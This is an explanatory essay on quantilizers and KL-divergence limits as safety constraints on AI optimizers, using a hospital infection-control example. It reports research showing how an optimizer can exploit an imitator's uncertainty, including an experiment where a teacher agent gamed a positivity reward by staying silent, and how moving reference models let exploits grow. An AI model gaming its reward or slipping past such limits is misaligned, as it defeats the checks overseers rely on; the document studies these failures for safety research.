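Predicting people too well causes a different problem. A participant in an online discussion of quantilizers observed that a very good model of a person might predict one action with near certainty, leaving almost nothing to select from. Another participant suggested varying the circumstances slightly, such as the order in which the person sees the options, and using the spread of predicted actions. Someone would then have to decide which circumstances to vary and by how much.

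A pretrained language model covers far more tasks than any set of demonstrations, and anyone with access to the model can sample from the same distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests prompting such a model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task. But a model trained on human text can also imitate people who only think they are good. The post warns that stronger selection makes it more likely to draw something inhuman, such as an imitation of a deceptive AI. Asking for an "extremely capable" person raises the risk even before selection, because the prompt helps determine the base distribution. One commenter thought the trade-off between selection and safety mattered less than whether the training distribution was safe. That seems right, since an unsafe output with a base probability of 5% could still have a probability of 50% under a limit of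 ten times the base probability.

The last candidate is a policy with a record of safe use, such as the hospital's current infection protocol. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts exploring from a prior policy. In one experiment with a real race car, the prior policy was trained on a fixed dataset, with a penalty for actions whose effects the learned model was uncertain about. Such a policy has the most direct evidence of safety, but only for the tasks it has performed. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learners that imitated a safe teacher with learners that imitated a teacher that ignored safety. The tasks were controlling a simple mathematical system, flying a simulated quadcopter, and using a language model to manage customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was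 considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

The table shows how a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would multiply the rate of a rare harm under each base. The rates for the staff and the pretrained model are invented for illustration.

| Base distribution | What it fails to cover | Base probability of the harm | Limit at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the list | Plans that nobody listed | 0.1% | 1% |
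| Hospital staff | Plans that no one on the staff would try | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Pretrained model | Safety that human text doesn't reflect | 1% | 10% |
| Current protocol, used 3,000 times without harm | New tasks | Up to 0.1% (95% confidence) | 1% |

The protocol has no recorded harm in 3,000 uses, but that can't rule out a harm that happens once in a thousand uses, so its limit is no better than the uniform list's.

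### When the base only predicts the people

Developers who want human behavior as the base usually have only a model that predicts it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a system can stay close to such a model and still stray from how people behave.

Suppose the hospital's staff would never stop the testing, but a model of them gives stopping a 1% chance. The model is very accurate, since the KL divergence from the staff to the model is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats. If a policy is identical to the model, its divergence to the model is zero, but its divergence to the staff is infinite because it sometimes stops the testing. Training an imitator makes the divergence from the people to the model small, but this does little to limit the divergence from a new policy to the people.

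Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the people and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For any utility function, any event that has never happened before, and any level of utility below the best achievable, some policy exceeds that level once the event occurs while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the lengths of the programs needed to describe the utility function, the event and the level, but not on how much data the imitator has seen or how long the agent goes on acting.

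The proof modifies each program that predicts the staff so that it makes the same predictions until the new event, say the first day of a new reporting system, and then pursues high utility. Data from before that day therefore can't distinguish the modified program from the original. If the modification takes Δ extra bits, the modified program has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, and always switching adds at most about Δ·ln 2 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. If Δ were 30, the imitator would give the switch about one chance in a billion, and making it certain would add 21 nats. The agent incurs this divergence only once and can then pursue reward indefinitely.

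More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unseen, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The imitator in the theorem is a proper posterior with a temperature of one. Some uncertainty about what people would do in a new situation is justified, and sampling from the imitator would rarely produce the switch. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. The danger in the theorem comes from an optimizer that searches for high-reward behavior among the possibilities left open by the imitator's uncertainty.

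Other ways of measuring distance can be worse. A 5% limit on total variation distance, the most that any event's probability can change, lets an agent raise the probability of an exploit from one in a billion to 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that score highest on the flawed reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

### The silent teacher

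Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the base policy. The network's design kept the agent within a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

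With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation when the teacher is silent. The teacher used much of its 20 nats at the start to establish the silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence and continuing took few nats. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed to stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

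A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain when it has one chance in 22,000 under the base. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than its budget suggested. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about equally frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token is therefore a poor safety measure for long tasks.

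The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behavior and keep it there with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the whole theorem, since Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian and the silence was merely unhelpful. The KL budgets were also large. With a budget of 0.5 nats, the probability of a 1-in-22,000 event could rise to at most about 8%.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people gives it. Suppose two models of the staff are plausible:

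| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean more often | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Close a ward | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| Stop testing | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 10% |

The imitator assigns the missing 10% of probability to asking a person for help. If the true model of the staff is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the true one. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the staff, so a limit on the first also holds for the second. A limit on the density ratio carries over too. Requests for help become rare over time, in the sense that the sum of their cubed probabilities is finite.

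Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, because all its models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behavior may limit what a superhuman system can achieve.

### References that move

All these guarantees assume that the base distribution b stays fixed. Developers often replace the reference model with a newer one, and each new guarantee holds only relative to the newer model. If each guarantee limits the density ratio, we can multiply the limits to bound the total change, but limits on KL divergence don't combine in a comparable way.

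Suppose the hospital allows 0.5 nats per round and uses each round's sampler as the reference for the next.

| Round | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original base | Chance of stopping the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 97% |

Every round stays within its budget, but the total divergence is more than four times the sum of the three budgets. The first round makes the exploit fairly common, and raising the probability of something common requires little divergence. Initial rarity gives only brief protection, since a one-in-a-million event could reach 5% after one round at this budget, 38% after two and 86% after three.

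The reference can also change without a formal update. In a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one researcher describes feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that the standard for a fairly good result rises over time. A rule such as "aim for the top 5% of results so far" then becomes more demanding each month, though its wording stays the same. The researcher hoped this might be safer than asking directly for superhuman work. The post's author wasn't reassured, because a series of small improvements could lead from an average person to a dangerous model. A base drawn from human behavior can change in the same way if the hospital's staff start to copy the AI's plans and developers then record the staff's behavior as the new base.

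Developers can keep the original model and measure every later version against it. In the example, the hospital would measure 3.1 nats after the second round and could stop there. But a fixed total budget eventually blocks improvements as well as exploits. If the hospital wants to go further, it has to treat the new model as a new base and check again how often that model produces harmful plans, since the evidence about the old base no longer applies.
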